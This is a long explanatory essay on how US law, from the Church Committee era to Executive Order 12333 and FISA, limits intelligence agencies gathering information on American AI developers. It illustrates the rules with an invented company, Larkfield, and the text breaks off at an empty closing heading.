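# Legal limits on intelligence agencies monitoring their own country's AI companies

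## What the limits are and why AI companies test them

Democracies allow their intelligence agencies to do things abroad that they forbid at home. To learn what AI companies can build, the US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, may read the email of an AI developer in Hangzhou but not one in San Francisco. Here, "AI developer" means a company that trains the most capable AI models. Most of the American rules behind this difference date from the 1970s and early 1980s, when Congress and successive Presidents set out to stop the agencies from spying on citizens.

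Those rules work best when the secrets a government needs are foreign. In AI, some of the most important secrets may belong to private companies at home. The Cipher Brief's opinion column *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* said that the most advanced American AI is in systems that developers build and use privately. *Testimony Before the U.S. House Committee on the Judiciary*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, said that AI far smarter than humans would transform the international order, even if the developers' own timelines are too optimistic. It concluded that the government has a critical interest in protecting the developers' trade secrets. Learning a company's secrets is a different task from protecting them, though, and the law makes learning them much harder.

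Legal freedom to spy does not guarantee knowledge. *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the DeepSeek Surprise*, a column in The Cipher Brief, discusses a Chinese AI developer whose V3 and R1 models upset assumptions about how many resources advanced AI requires. No American privacy rule shielded DeepSeek, yet according to the column, it was difficult to say how much US intelligence had known before the models came out. US agencies might therefore lack a clear view of American AI companies even without the legal limits.

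### Who does what

Foreign intelligence services gather secrets about other countries. In the United States, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) does this mainly through human sources and the NSA through intercepted signals. The main directive on their work is *Executive Order 12333*, which Ronald Reagan signed in 1981 and George W. Bush largely rewrote in 2008. It allows the CIA to hunt foreign spies but bars it from taking on "internal security functions within the United States".

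A domestic security service looks for spies, saboteurs and terrorists inside its own country. Britain's is MI5, which is separate from the police. Its officers have no power of arrest and rely on the police when a case goes to court. The United States has no separate service, and the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) is both a police force and the lead agency against foreign spies on American soil. If someone steals an AI developer's files, the FBI may therefore open a criminal case, a counterintelligence case or both, and different rules apply to each.

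Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, is the nearest counterpart to the NSA. It includes the National Cyber Security Centre, which advises companies on defending their networks. The NSA also has a defensive role and is responsible for securing the government's most sensitive systems. Either agency may therefore advise an AI developer without having intercepted any communications.

Civilian regulators differ from all of these. They license, inspect and demand documents, usually in the open and under a statute written for the purpose. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department placed export controls on two models made by the AI developer Anthropic, which then shut off access to them for everyone. Few intelligence agencies could do as much to a company in their own country. Yet the Commerce Department is not on the President's list of the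 Intelligence Community, the US agencies and offices that carry out intelligence work, and the order does not restrict authorised civil and criminal law enforcement. Powers also vary a good deal within the Intelligence Community. The intelligence offices of the State, Treasury, Energy and Homeland Security departments may collect information only openly or from public sources.

### The terms

*Foreign intelligence* means information about the capabilities, intentions or activities of foreign governments, organisations or persons, or of international terrorists. Much of the difficulty with AI developers comes from this definition, even before any prohibition applies. A model that an American company trained in an American data centre may matter enormously to national security, but information about its capabilities is information about an American company, and counts as foreign intelligence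 only if it has some foreign connection.

Such connections are common. Axios reported that in February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot of using thousands of accounts to hold millions of exchanges with its model Claude, and of training their own models on the answers, a practice known as distillation. Their activity falls within the definition because they are foreign organisations, although much of the evidence would be in an American company's logs.

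*Counterintelligence* is information and activity meant to detect or stop spying and sabotage done for foreign powers, organisations or persons. An engineer who takes a bribe from a foreign ministry to copy a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) is clearly spying. Distillation is less clear, because the accounts query a publicly sold product, and lawyers could disagree over whether that is espionage.

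Congress wrote a tighter test for surveillance inside the United States into the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA). The *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the US agencies, explains the test. Information about a foreign power must *relate to* national defence, foreign affairs or protection against a listed threat, and if it concerns an American, it must be *necessary* to one of those purposes. In February 2025 the special court that supervises FISA surveillance refused a government application on drug trafficking because the NSA's and CIA's procedures did not explicitly include the higher standard. The court approved the application in April, after the government had amended the procedures.

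A *United States person* is a citizen, a permanent resident, a group made up substantially of either, or a corporation incorporated in the United States. An AI developer incorporated in the United States therefore has much the same standing as a citizen. The President's order excludes corporations that foreign governments direct and control, and FISA similarly excludes corporations that are themselves foreign powers.

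*Targeting* means deliberately aiming collection at a particular person, company or account. The legal threshold for it depends heavily on the target's nationality and location. ODNI estimated that during 2025 the agencies targeted 349,823 foreigners abroad under Section 702, the part of FISA that allowed them to collect without individual warrants and with compelled help from US companies. They had about 606 targets under the parts of FISA that require a judge to find probable cause in each case, and 49 of those were United States persons.

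*Incidental collection* happens when an agency targets one person and picks up another person's words or details because the target was in contact with that person or spoke of them. "Incidental" means only that the other person was not the target. The agency may still expect to collect their information. For example, an agency that targets a foreign investor knows that the investor talks to Americans.

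### What a government would want to know

Whatever the law allows, a government would want to know how capable an AI developer's unreleased models are, how much of the developer's research AI has taken over, how much computing power it has, how well it guards its systems, and whether any foreign government has leverage over it.

Anyone can test a released model, but outsiders cannot test an internal-only model, which the developer's staff use but the developer has neither released nor announced. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, expects the most advanced systems to exist first, and perhaps only, inside the companies that build them. It reasons that skilled AI researchers are a developer's scarcest resource and that a model able to do their work speeds up the making of the next model, so a developer gains by keeping such a model away from competitors and outside oversight. This forecast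 is based on incentives and could be wrong, for instance if developers need the revenue from selling their best models. Government action may add to the incentive for secrecy. After the June export controls, Axios suggested that American developers might be wary of showing their strongest models for fear of more intervention.

It is, if anything, harder for outsiders to see how much of a developer's research AI now does than to see what its models can do. A model's ability eventually becomes visible when the developer releases it, but outsiders may never learn how the developer divides research between people and AI, except from what executives choose to say. Executives have reasons both to boast and to keep quiet.

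Computing power leaves more traces. Large data centres need land, planning permission, cooling and a lot of electricity, and the developer has to buy chips from a supplier. An outside observer could estimate a site's size fairly well, but couldn't tell from the building's appearance whether the chips inside were answering customers' questions or training a new model.

The Cipher Brief column treats the theft of internal models as the real danger to US interests and argues that developers cannot protect these models alone, which is a case for government help. The government can help protect a model only if it knows that the model exists and where it is, so a developer that wants help has to give up some secrecy.

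Outsiders can see only some foreign influence on AI companies. Some investments are public, though Delaware, where many American companies incorporate, does not publish the names of their shareholders. Staff often list their employers and universities online. But outsiders would not see a foreign security service pressuring an engineer's family, and quite possibly the developer would not either. Intelligence agencies' claim to investigate is strongest for foreign influence, because this is ordinary counterintelligence. It is weakest for what a domestic model can do and its role in domestic research, which outsiders can see least.

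For most of these questions, the developer is the best source. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, some of whom were researchers at Google DeepMind, note that organisations building frontier systems already have much of the information needed to manage the risks. They propose that developers report safety-critical information to government, industry and civil society. A government could then learn a great deal without intercepting anything, if developers report fully and honestly.

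### An imagined company

Larkfield, an invented AI developer, will serve as an example for applying the rules. It is incorporated in Delaware and has its headquarters in San Francisco and an office in London. A sovereign wealth fund in the Gulf owns a minority of its shares but has no control over its decisions. About a third of its researchers are foreign citizens. Some are US permanent residents, others are in the US on work visas, and a few dozen work in London. Larkfield has an internal-only model that does much of its research. The model proposes experiments, writes the code, runs the tests and drafts the results for a shrinking number of human staff to read. No government official knows how capable it is.

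Larkfield is a United States person. The Gulf fund's shares do not change that, because a minority stake falls well short of direction and control by a foreign government. Larkfield runs the London office as a branch, so the office is part of the same Delaware corporation. A British subsidiary would fall outside the wording of the American definition because it would be incorporated abroad.

Not all of the company's staff share its status as a United States person. A Chinese researcher on a work visa is not one, but a Chinese colleague with a green card is. While the researcher is in San Francisco, the FBI would still normally need a court order to tap her phone, because FISA also requires one for foreigners inside the country. When she visits Shanghai, she is a foreigner abroad, and an agency may target her far more easily if it expects her messages to contain foreign intelligence. But it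 is not allowed to target her in order to read Larkfield's email, a practice lawyers call reverse targeting.

### Targeting, keeping and receiving

Arguments about whether an agency "can spy on" a company like Larkfield tend to run together three questions that have different answers.

One limit concerns whether an agency may target the company. Surveillance inside the United States under FISA requires a judge to find probable cause that the target is a *foreign power* or an *agent of a foreign power*, the two kinds of target the statute allows, and owning a very capable model is not evidence that a company is either. The President's order separately bars agencies other than the FBI from collecting foreign intelligence inside the United States to learn about the domestic activities of United States persons, and training a model in California is a domestic activity.

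Separate rules govern what an agency may do with information it picks up by accident. Suppose the NSA lawfully intercepts an official of the Gulf fund, who tells a colleague that Larkfield's model now does the work of four hundred researchers. The NSA did not target Larkfield, but it now has information it was not allowed to go looking for. Its procedures limit how it may store, search and share that information. If the NSA writes a report on the fund's plans, it will usually replace Larkfield's name with a phrase such as "a U.S. person", a practice agencies call masking. A reader of the report who needs the name can ask for it. The government can therefore learn about domestic AI developers by accident, but only occasionally, and which developers it learns about will depend on whom their foreign contacts happen to talk to.

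The last question is whether an agency may receive information that others hand over. The President's order permits agencies to collect information with the consent of the person concerned, so Larkfield could invite the NSA to test its model, as Executive Order 14409 now provides for some models. Other parts of the government might also hold relevant material. The Commerce Department might have a licence application describing the model, or the FBI might have seized copies of Larkfield's files from a thief. Department heads must generally give the Director of National Intelligence access to information relevant to national security, unless the law, the President or the Attorney General excludes it. An intelligence agency that receives such material must still follow its Attorney General procedures, the detailed rules on information about United States persons that the Attorney General approves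 for each agency.

Agencies also face limits on receiving information from others. An agency may not ask someone else to do what the order forbids it to do itself, so the NSA could not get around the ban on targeting Larkfield by sending a contractor to do it. A harder case is an unhappy engineer who walks into a government office with a copy of Larkfield's test results, because the engineer has consented to hand them over but Larkfield, the United States person whom the information concerns, has not.

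## The Church Committee and the origin of the American limits, 1975 to 1981

In 1975 a Senate committee found that American telegraph companies had agreed to give the government copies of their customers' telegrams, and had done so for thirty years without the customers' knowledge. An engineer who brings Larkfield's test results to a government office raises the same problem on a far smaller scale, because the results belong partly to someone else.

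The Church Committee took its name from its chairman, Senator Frank Church of Idaho. In December 1974 the New York Times alleged that the CIA was spying on American citizens. *CI in the Turbulent 1960s and 1970s*, a history of US counterintelligence, traces a presidential commission and two congressional inquiries to that article. The committee published its findings on Americans' rights in April 1976. Book II, *Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans*, gives the conclusions, and Book III, *Supplementary Detailed Staff Reports on Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans*, gives the evidence programme by programme.

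### SHAMROCK

Wartime censorship law had given the military access to all international telegrams until the end of the war. On 18 August 1945 the Army sent two representatives to New York to persuade the telegraph companies to continue that access in secret. The Church Committee's *National Security Agency Surveillance Affecting Americans*, the part of Book III on the NSA, reconstructs what followed from the Army's own letters. ITT refused. Western Union agreed to cooperate unless the Attorney General ruled the interception illegal. The Army representatives then returned to ITT and suggested that it would not want to be the only company that refused. ITT's president agreed, provided that the Attorney General found the programme legal, and RCA's president also waited to hear from the Attorney General. The companies' lawyers all advised against taking part.

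The committee found no document in which the Attorney General, Tom Clark, gave the companies that answer in 1945. ITT and Western Union started anyway by the beginning of September, and RCA by October. In 1947 the companies asked for assurances from the President, as well as the Attorney General and the Secretary of Defense, that their help was essential and that nobody would prosecute them. James Forrestal, the Secretary of Defense, spoke for President Truman when he gave ITT and RCA that assurance in December 1947, but he warned them that he could not bind his successors. His successor, Louis Johnson, repeated the assurance in 1949. There is no evidence that the companies ever asked again, although the programme, codenamed SHAMROCK, ran until May 1975.

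Forrestal's department seems to have known that the assurances were worth little. In June 1948 it asked Congress to relax section 605 of the Communications Act, which forbade telegraph companies to divulge messages. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the change in a closed session, though not unanimously, and let its chairman decide whether to send it to the full Senate. The department's representative said he did not want the bill debated on the floor so late in the session, and it went no further. One defence official thought the attempt had at least given the administration a strong enough argument to keep the companies cooperating.

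At first the government wanted the enciphered telegrams of certain foreign targets. RCA did not want its own staff to sort messages, so it gave the Army an office and the paper tapes of all its international traffic, on the unwritten understanding that the Army would pick out only certain foreign messages. In 1963 RCA's subsidiary RCA Global began to store telegrams on magnetic tape. By 1964 the NSA, which had inherited SHAMROCK when it was created in 1952, could search the tapes electronically and pull out the telegrams of any American whose name was on its lists. Couriers took the tapes to Maryland and back every day until 1966, when the CIA rented an office in lower Manhattan, disguised as a television tape company, where the NSA could copy them. By the programme's last two or three years, NSA analysts were reviewing about 150,000 telegrams a month.

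The NSA never told the three companies that it was reading Americans' telegrams, and no official at any of them could remember asking. The companies received no payment and said they had acted out of patriotism, which may well be true.

Voluntary cooperation failed as a safeguard. The executives of 1945 were worried about their own liability, and about a trade union that might expose them, so they bargained for protection from prosecution rather than for limits on what the government could read. Later, only a few people in each company, mostly middle managers, knew about the arrangement. They assumed it had been valid when it was made, and nobody senior reviewed it. Customers had the most to lose, but they could not object because they did not know about it.

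Western Union is a partial exception, because its successor for overseas traffic, Western Union International, questioned the arrangement and eventually got out. In 1968 a vice president of the successor company came across the NSA's microfilm machine in the transmission room, and the company asked the courier what the basis for it was. He replied that he was from the Defense Department and did not know. Officials later discovered that copying was still going on, and the company's part in SHAMROCK ended in 1972, 27 years after Western Union first agreed to take part.

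### Watch lists, letters and files

The NSA's lists of American names went back to the early 1960s, when the FBI sent it the names of citizens and businesses that had dealings with Cuba. The lists grew quickly after October 1967, when the Army asked for evidence that foreign governments were steering the civil rights and anti-war movements. Between 1967 and 1973, about 1,200 American names went onto what the NSA called its watch list for civil disturbances, roughly 950 of them from the FBI. The NSA produced about 2,000 reports from the lists. In 1969 it gave the programme a charter and a codename, MINARET, and told its staff to conceal the agency's part in it. The Church Committee found no evidence of significant foreign support for or control over the protesters.

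The NSA had selected these Americans' messages by name. But when the Justice Department questioned the lists in 1973, the NSA's director, Lew Allen, answered that the agency had collected the messages as "an incidental and unintended act" while intercepting foreign communications. MINARET is a good reason to ask how an agency selected messages before accepting its claim that it collected them incidentally.

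The CIA ran its own search for foreign influence on dissenters, Operation CHAOS. It began in August 1967 with a new group inside the CIA's counterintelligence staff, according to the chapter *Special Operations Group* in the report of the Rockefeller Commission, a presidential inquiry. The Church Committee reported that by 1973 the CIA had indexed some 300,000 people on a computer and opened files on about 7,200 Americans and more than 100 domestic groups. The CIA also opened and photographed nearly a quarter of a million first-class letters between 1953 and 1973, and the FBI opened at least 130,000 between 1940 and 1966. CIA officials knew that opening mail was illegal and worried about exposure.

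Besides watching groups, the FBI ran covert programmes from 1956 to 1971 to disrupt them and discredit their members. The programmes were called COINTELPRO, short for "counterintelligence program". The Office of Justice Programs (1992) lists the targets as the Communist Party, the Socialist Workers Party, the Ku Klux Klan, black nationalist groups and the New Left. Agents wrote anonymous letters to break up marriages and get people sacked. They sent Martin Luther King a recording from microphones in his hotel rooms, with a note that he and his advisers read as a threat to release the recording unless he killed himself.

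The Church Committee traced COINTELPRO partly to the FBI's frustration with Supreme Court rulings that limited the government's power to prosecute members of dissident groups. The FBI responded by acting against them in secret, without court review.

### The Keith decision

The courts had begun to limit domestic surveillance before the Church Committee existed. In Michigan, the federal government charged three people with conspiring to destroy government property, and one of them, Plamondon, with bombing a CIA office in Ann Arbor. Government agents had overheard Plamondon on wiretaps that Attorney General John Mitchell had approved without a judge's authorization. The trial judge, Damon Keith, ruled the wiretaps unlawful in what lawyers still call the Keith case. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld his ruling without dissent in *United States v. United States District Court* (1972), holding that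 the government must get a judge's approval before conducting this type of domestic security surveillance.

The government had argued that security threats were too subtle for judges to evaluate and that secrets would leak from judges' offices. The court replied that judges already handled secrets in espionage cases, and that if the Attorney General's officials could not explain a threat to a judge, they might not have probable cause. It also pointed out that later review would never cover surveillance that didn't lead to a prosecution, and intelligence work seldom does.

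The justices deliberately did not address foreign powers or their agents. They defined a domestic organisation as one made up of American citizens with no significant connection to a foreign power, and admitted that some cases would be hard to classify. They suggested that Congress might write looser standards for domestic security than for ordinary crime, and send sensitive applications to a special court.

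Lower courts soon faced this gap. In *Zweibon v. Mitchell* (1975), the government had tapped the Jewish Defense League, an American group whose actions against Soviet officials were harming relations with Moscow. The trial court accepted that the danger to foreign relations made a warrant unnecessary. The federal appeals court in Washington disagreed, and held that the government needed a warrant to tap a domestic organisation that was neither an agent of a foreign power nor working with one. On that reasoning, the government could not tap Larkfield without a warrant just because a model affected relations with China.

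Keith also helped to end MINARET. In October 1973 Attorney General Elliot Richardson relied on the decision when he told the NSA to stop sending watch-list material to the FBI and the Secret Service. The NSA also feared that criminal trials would expose its methods, and the government had already dropped one prosecution to avoid that. No court ever ruled on the watch lists themselves, and the committee warned that without legislation the NSA could restart them whenever the executive ordered it to.

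### The rules that followed

In February 1976, before the committee issued its final reports, President Gerald Ford signed Executive Order 11905, which restricted what foreign intelligence agencies could collect on Americans. In response to SHAMROCK and MINARET, it barred the NSA from intercepting messages into or out of the United States except under procedures approved by the Attorney General. In response to the CIA's mail opening, it required the agencies to obey the postal laws. It also limited infiltrating domestic groups and collecting information about Americans' domestic activities, in response to CHAOS. The limit on collecting information had an exception for information about corporations that amounted to foreign intelligence or counterintelligence, so companies had less protection than individuals from the start.

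Edward Levi, Ford's Attorney General, issued guidelines for the FBI a month later, in response to COINTELPRO and to open-ended investigations. The FBI had investigated the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People for more than 25 years over possible Communist connections, although a report in the first year said that the organisation steered clear of Communist activities. The Levi guidelines allowed domestic security investigations only where people's activities involved, or would involve, both violence and a breach of federal law. They also required specific facts for a full investigation, set time limits on lesser inquiries, and had the Justice Department review the FBI's cases.

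The Church Committee found that members of Congress had rarely asked how the intelligence agencies spent the money Congress gave them. To correct this failure, the Senate created a permanent intelligence committee in May 1976, and the House did the same in July 1977. This gave the agencies someone outside the executive branch to report to, although committee members usually cannot disclose the secrets they learn there.

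In January 1978 President Jimmy Carter replaced Ford's order with Executive Order 12036. The FBI and CIA had carried out hundreds of break-ins during the 1960s, and Attorneys General had sometimes learned of wiretaps only afterwards. Carter's order required intelligence agencies to get a warrant before acting against a United States person wherever police would need one, unless the President had authorised the type of activity and the Attorney General had found probable cause that the person was an agent of a foreign power. The order also forbade agencies to ask others to do what it prohibited. The federal narcotics bureau had made such a request in 1970, when it believed that it could not lawfully tap public telephones in New York and asked the NSA to monitor the international circuits that carried the calls.

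FISA, which Congress passed in October 1978, covered surveillance of foreign powers and their agents inside the United States, a question that Keith had left open. It created a special court of federal judges to approve this surveillance, much as the Supreme Court had suggested for domestic cases. Congress never wrote the looser domestic standards that the justices had invited. Forrestal had given ITT and RCA spoken assurances in a meeting, but under FISA a communications company that helped with surveillance needed a court order or a written certification. If it followed either, its customers could not sue it.

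By 1981 many in Washington thought the new rules had made the agencies timid. Ronald Reagan's Executive Order 12333, issued that December, encouraged collection more than Carter's order had, but kept the main protections for United States persons and the procedures approved by the Attorney General.

The Church Committee wanted a statute defining what the NSA could do to Americans. Congress debated a charter for the intelligence agencies but never passed one. FISA sets some of the limits, and many of the others depend on an executive order, which a President can amend without a vote in Congress.

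### Dissenters and AI developers

Nearly all the targets in Book II were dissenters: protesters, churches, student groups, civil rights leaders, and occasionally a senator. The government did not watch any of them because of a machine they had built, so it is fair to argue that the rules of the 1970s fit AI developers badly. Keith relied heavily on the danger to political speech and the vagueness of "domestic security". How well a model can break into computer networks is a much more precise question than whether somebody is subversive, and a list of test scores expresses no political opinion. The court also said that standards could vary with the government's need and the rights at stake.

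A company may also have a weaker claim to privacy than a person does. The Church Committee raised this in a footnote. It asked whether the government should be allowed to know which company was involved if the NSA overheard an American executive negotiating to sell a foreign government large quantities of a crucial material. The committee gave no answer, and the same question could now be asked about AI developers. More broadly, Levi told the committee that no warrant was necessary to pass on what the NSA had picked up incidentally about Americans, while the law professor Philip Heymann thought that there should be one.

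Some businesses were also targets. Besides the companies trading with Cuba, the Kennedy administration had the FBI wiretap a lobbyist and a Washington law firm. Robert Jackson warned as Attorney General in 1940 that people in office tend to see subversion in anyone who might replace them, and officials can take the same view of a company that opposes their policies. They can also do more damage to a company than to most protesters, because the company depends on them for contracts, licences and export permission, as Anthropic found in June 2026. An official with that power who could also read the company's email would know what it planned to tell Congress, which of its staff disagreed, and how long it could hold out.

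In SHAMROCK, the NSA set out to get foreign telegrams from RCA and ended up able to search everyone's. Collecting data from an AI developer would pose a similar difficulty, because its servers hold customers' conversations as well as research, and its staff argue about politics over the same email system that carries their test results. An agency that wanted only Larkfield's capability scores would find it hard to take them secretly without also taking much of this other material.

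The reply is convincing against secret surveillance but much less so against open demands for information. Book II itself distinguished the two, because people affected by open government action under a statute know what is happening and can go to court, while the targets of covert intelligence work could do neither. COINTELPRO and CHAOS give no reason to oppose a law that makes every AI developer report its test results. COINTELPRO may even be a reason to support such a law, if agencies with no lawful way to get information are more tempted to get it unlawfully.

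Voluntary deals with intelligence agencies are harder to judge, because SHAMROCK was also voluntary. A developer that opens its models to the NSA today may likewise be reluctant to be the only one refusing, and may be relying on assurances that do not bind the next administration. Written terms on what the agency may keep and whom it may tell would give the developer a protection that ITT and RCA never asked for.

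## Executive Order 12333 applied to an American AI company

Suppose a White House official asks the NSA and the CIA how much of Larkfield's research the company's internal-only model now does. Nobody suspects the company of wrongdoing, but the official thinks the President should know. Whether the agencies may try to find out depends mainly on Part 2 of Executive Order 12333 and the procedures each agency has adopted to carry it out.

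An intelligence agency may properly ask how an American AI company divides its research between people and software, since Executive Order 12333, in its 2008 version, has the agencies collect intelligence to meet priorities that the President sets. But the order also limits each agency's purposes. The NSA collects signals intelligence for "foreign intelligence and counterintelligence purposes", and the CIA collects for the same two purposes. Information about how an American company divides its research is not obviously foreign intelligence or counterintelligence, so the agencies' lawyers would have doubts even before they reached the rules on United States persons.

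### Whom the order protects

As a Delaware corporation, Larkfield is a United States person. The order's exception for foreign-controlled companies covers only those controlled by a foreign government. If a private AI developer in Hangzhou set up a Delaware subsidiary, the subsidiary would also be a United States person unless the Chinese state controlled it. People disagree about how much control the Chinese state has over private companies, and an agency's lawyers would have to decide whether it controlled the subsidiary. A foreign citizen with a green card is a United States person only if the agency knows about the green card.

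Agencies often don't know whom they are dealing with, so their procedures include presumptions. The NSA's are in the Department of Defense's *Procedures Governing the Conduct of DoD Intelligence Activities* (2021), the signals intelligence annex to the department's main intelligence manual. The NSA presumes that an organisation in the United States is a United States person, and that one abroad or in an unknown location is not. Specific information can overturn either presumption, and the NSA must take reasonable steps to check. Larkfield is therefore protected before anyone looks up its registration, but a secretive start-up with servers in several countries might not be until an analyst works out where it is.

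### What they may collect

Section 2.3 allows agencies to collect, keep or pass on information about United States persons only under procedures that the Attorney General has approved. It lists ten kinds of information that the procedures must permit. Several plainly would not help the official, such as information from a lawful drugs or terrorism investigation, or images from overhead reconnaissance that is not directed at specific United States persons.

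The list includes publicly available information, so the official will get some information. The agencies may read Larkfield's papers, job advertisements and interviews with its chief executive. An analyst can learn something about automation from these public sources, for example by noticing that Larkfield has stopped hiring junior researchers. Whether data that anyone can buy counts as public is disputed.

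The list also includes information needed to protect the safety of people or organisations. The clause gives the targets, victims and hostages of terrorists as examples. The procedures must be consistent with the missions in Part 1 of the order, so an agency with a foreign intelligence mission does not acquire a domestic safety mission because some information would be useful for safety. An official who thinks advanced AI could kill people might well cite the clause, and the argument isn't absurd, but the same limit applies.

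Foreign intelligence is a more promising basis, because the order expressly includes foreign intelligence about corporations, and many of Larkfield's researchers are foreign citizens without green cards. Under a literal reading of the definition, the daily work of a Chinese engineer on a work visa in San Francisco is the activity of a foreign person, and a report on how a model took over her experiments would be foreign intelligence. Few agency lawyers would be happy with that reading, but the definition alone does not rule it out.

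The proviso in section 2.3(b) bars the NSA and the CIA from collecting anything beyond public information for this request. Agencies other than the FBI may collect significant foreign intelligence inside the United States if they cannot get it otherwise, but not "for the purpose of acquiring information concerning the domestic activities of United States persons". The test is the purpose of the collection, which the official stated in the request. An analyst who presented the work as a study of foreign engineers would still be collecting to learn what Larkfield does in California.

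The order's wording treats the FBI differently. It assigns collection inside the country to the FBI or, in significant cases, to "other authorized elements", and then restricts "such elements". The restriction therefore applies to those other elements but not to the FBI. The FBI would still need to show that it was seeking foreign intelligence or counterintelligence, and it has its own guidelines from the Attorney General.

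The proviso has other gaps. It is part of a sentence about collection inside the United States, so it does not clearly cover what the NSA intercepts in London. It also restricts foreign intelligence collection but does not mention counterintelligence, an omission that matters if Larkfield has a spy on its staff.

A shrewder official would instead ask how far Chinese AI developers have automated their research and whether they are ahead of the Americans. The NSA could study the Chinese developers without difficulty, but its information about the American ones would be limited to public sources and whatever those companies chose to tell it.

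### How they may collect it

Even if the official's lawyers overcame the proviso, section 2.4 would limit the methods agencies could use. It requires them to use the least intrusive technique feasible inside the United States and against United States persons abroad. Interception would be hard to justify under that standard as long as Larkfield might answer a written request.

Section 2.4 also treats the agencies differently. The CIA may not carry out electronic surveillance inside the country except for training, testing and countermeasures against hostile surveillance. Only the FBI may search premises without consent or follow a United States person inside the country, apart from exceptions that mostly concern military personnel and the agencies' own employees and contractors. The section places no similar ban on electronic surveillance by the NSA, because interception is its job.

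Section 2.5 and FISA together prevent the NSA from tapping Larkfield. Under section 2.5, the Attorney General may approve techniques for which the police would need a warrant, but must first determine in each case that there is probable cause to believe the technique is directed against a foreign power or its agent. Larkfield is neither, however important its model may be. The Attorney General must also follow FISA for any electronic surveillance it covers.

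The CIA might consider placing someone at Larkfield. Section 2.9 forbids anyone acting for an agency to participate in an American organisation without disclosing the affiliation to its officials, except under procedures that the Attorney General has approved. The agency's head or a delegate must also find that the participation is essential to a lawful purpose, which does not include evading section 2.3. An agency may use a hidden participant to influence an organisation only if the agency is the FBI conducting a lawful investigation, or if the organisation is made up mostly of foreigners and appears to be acting for a foreign power. Only about a third of Larkfield's researchers are foreign citizens.

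An engineer who already works at Larkfield and agrees to talk to the CIA is a harder case. She joined for her own reasons, so lawyers could argue about whether she takes part in the company on the agency's behalf. The answer probably doesn't matter much here, because once the CIA gives her questions to answer about Larkfield's research, it is collecting information and the proviso applies again.

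### Looking in the files

The official might now suggest that the agencies just check the information they already have. The order barely covers this, and whether they may do it depends on the Attorney General procedures.

Defense Department Manual 5240.01 covers the NSA and the military intelligence agencies. Under the 1982 rules it replaced, electronic data counted as "collected" only after someone had processed it into intelligible form, so an agency could hold a large store of raw intercepts without officially having collected them. The department revised the manual in August 2016. Under the new definition, described in the Department of Defense's *Fact Sheet* (2016), an agency collects information when it receives it, whether or not it keeps it. Looking at a web page without copying or using it does not count as collection.

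Information also counts as collected when someone volunteers it. If Larkfield's unhappy engineer hands the company's test results to an NSA officer, the NSA has collected information about a United States person at that moment and needs a ground for keeping it. The engineer's willingness is not enough, because the consent would have to come from Larkfield.

The Department of Defense's annex also restricts searching the NSA's store of foreign communications for Larkfield's name. It permits searches meant to retrieve foreign messages to, from or about a United States person only in listed circumstances, which include consent, a current FISA order and work on foreign hacking. The Attorney General can also approve a search about someone with a foreign connection, for up to 90 days, if the purpose is to protect things such as critical infrastructure or classified information. Larkfield has a foreign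 connection through its Gulf shareholder, but finding out how much research a model does is not one of the listed protective purposes.

The rules are looser for metadata, the records of who contacted whom and when. The NSA may analyse metadata regardless of people's nationality or location, provided that it has documented a valid purpose such as foreign intelligence. This analysis could show that Larkfield's executives call the Gulf fund every Friday, but it would reveal almost nothing about the model.

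How long an agency may keep information depends on what it is. The main periods for the NSA are:

- Signals intelligence that nobody has yet evaluated: five years from collection. The director can add up to 20 more, with a written explanation to the congressional intelligence committees.
- Encrypted messages: long enough to break them. The five years start only when the NSA has made a message readable, so it could hold one for decades.
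- Foreign messages that an analyst has judged to be foreign intelligence: permanently, even if they contain details about Larkfield.
- Domestic messages for which the police would have needed a warrant: not at all, unless the Attorney General finds that keeping them is lawful and their contents indicate a threat of death or serious injury.

The CIA's 2017 procedures, *Central Intelligence Agency Intelligence Activities*, similarly set a five-year retention limit for the most sensitive unevaluated material, such as intercepted private communications, and allow up to 25 years for less sensitive material.

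NSA (2022) applies these procedures to employees doing cybersecurity and research as well as interception, so an NSA engineer who visits Larkfield to help secure its servers would still have to follow them.

The official would therefore get a memo based on public sources. But the Director of National Intelligence may send "advisory tasking" to departments outside the Intelligence Community, which must respond as fully as they can within their own rules. The Commerce Department, for example, might have relevant information in its files. The official could also ask Larkfield directly.

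### Changing one fact

The result is sensitive to small changes in the company's circumstances, and not always in ways that its managers would expect.

If Larkfield turned its London branch into a British subsidiary, the same researchers would work for a foreign organisation, and information about its capabilities would be foreign intelligence by definition. If the subsidiary ran the automated research, the NSA could in principle target it abroad to find out how the automation works. The NSA could not use this as a way to target the parent company, because the annex bans reverse targeting. Any American citizens in the London office would keep their own protection. In practice, the two companies' research would be hard to separate. The NSA would also collect messages between London and San Francisco, and much of what it learned about the subsidiary would be true of Larkfield.

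A foreign spy on the company's staff would change the legal position more. Suppose the FBI has good evidence that an engineer is copying files for a foreign ministry. The proviso does not apply to information about her, because it is counterintelligence, and she may be an agent of a foreign power, which would satisfy section 2.5. The investigators would need to know what she could reach and what she sent. If she photographed a chart showing the model's share of the company's research, the FBI would then have the answer the official wanted in its files. The order also lets agencies share information with one another so that the recipient can decide whether it is relevant and may be kept, although signals intelligence has separate rules.

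That is still a poor way to monitor an AI developer. The government would see only what the spy took, which might be last year's results, and it would see nothing at companies without a known spy. Larkfield itself would not become a target just because one of its employees was one. An investigation prolonged to watch the model would no longer serve the purpose that justified it.

The NSA can test Larkfield's model or read its research logs if the company consents. Under the annex, consent for signals intelligence has to be given case by case, by the United States person or by someone with legal authority to consent for them. Larkfield's board can consent for the company, but it is much less clear that it can consent for customers whose conversations are on the same servers. Even with consent, the NSA would need a reason within its own mission, such as securing government systems.

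A contract with an intelligence agency also changes what that agency may do. The order lets agencies other than the FBI collect information inside the United States about their contractors, and their contractors' employees, when they need it to protect intelligence sources and methods. The ban on physical surveillance also has an exception for these people. If Larkfield sold its model to the NSA, the NSA would still have no general right to study Larkfield's research, but it could check on the staff who handled NSA secrets in ways the order would forbid at a company with no contract.

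### How firm the limit is

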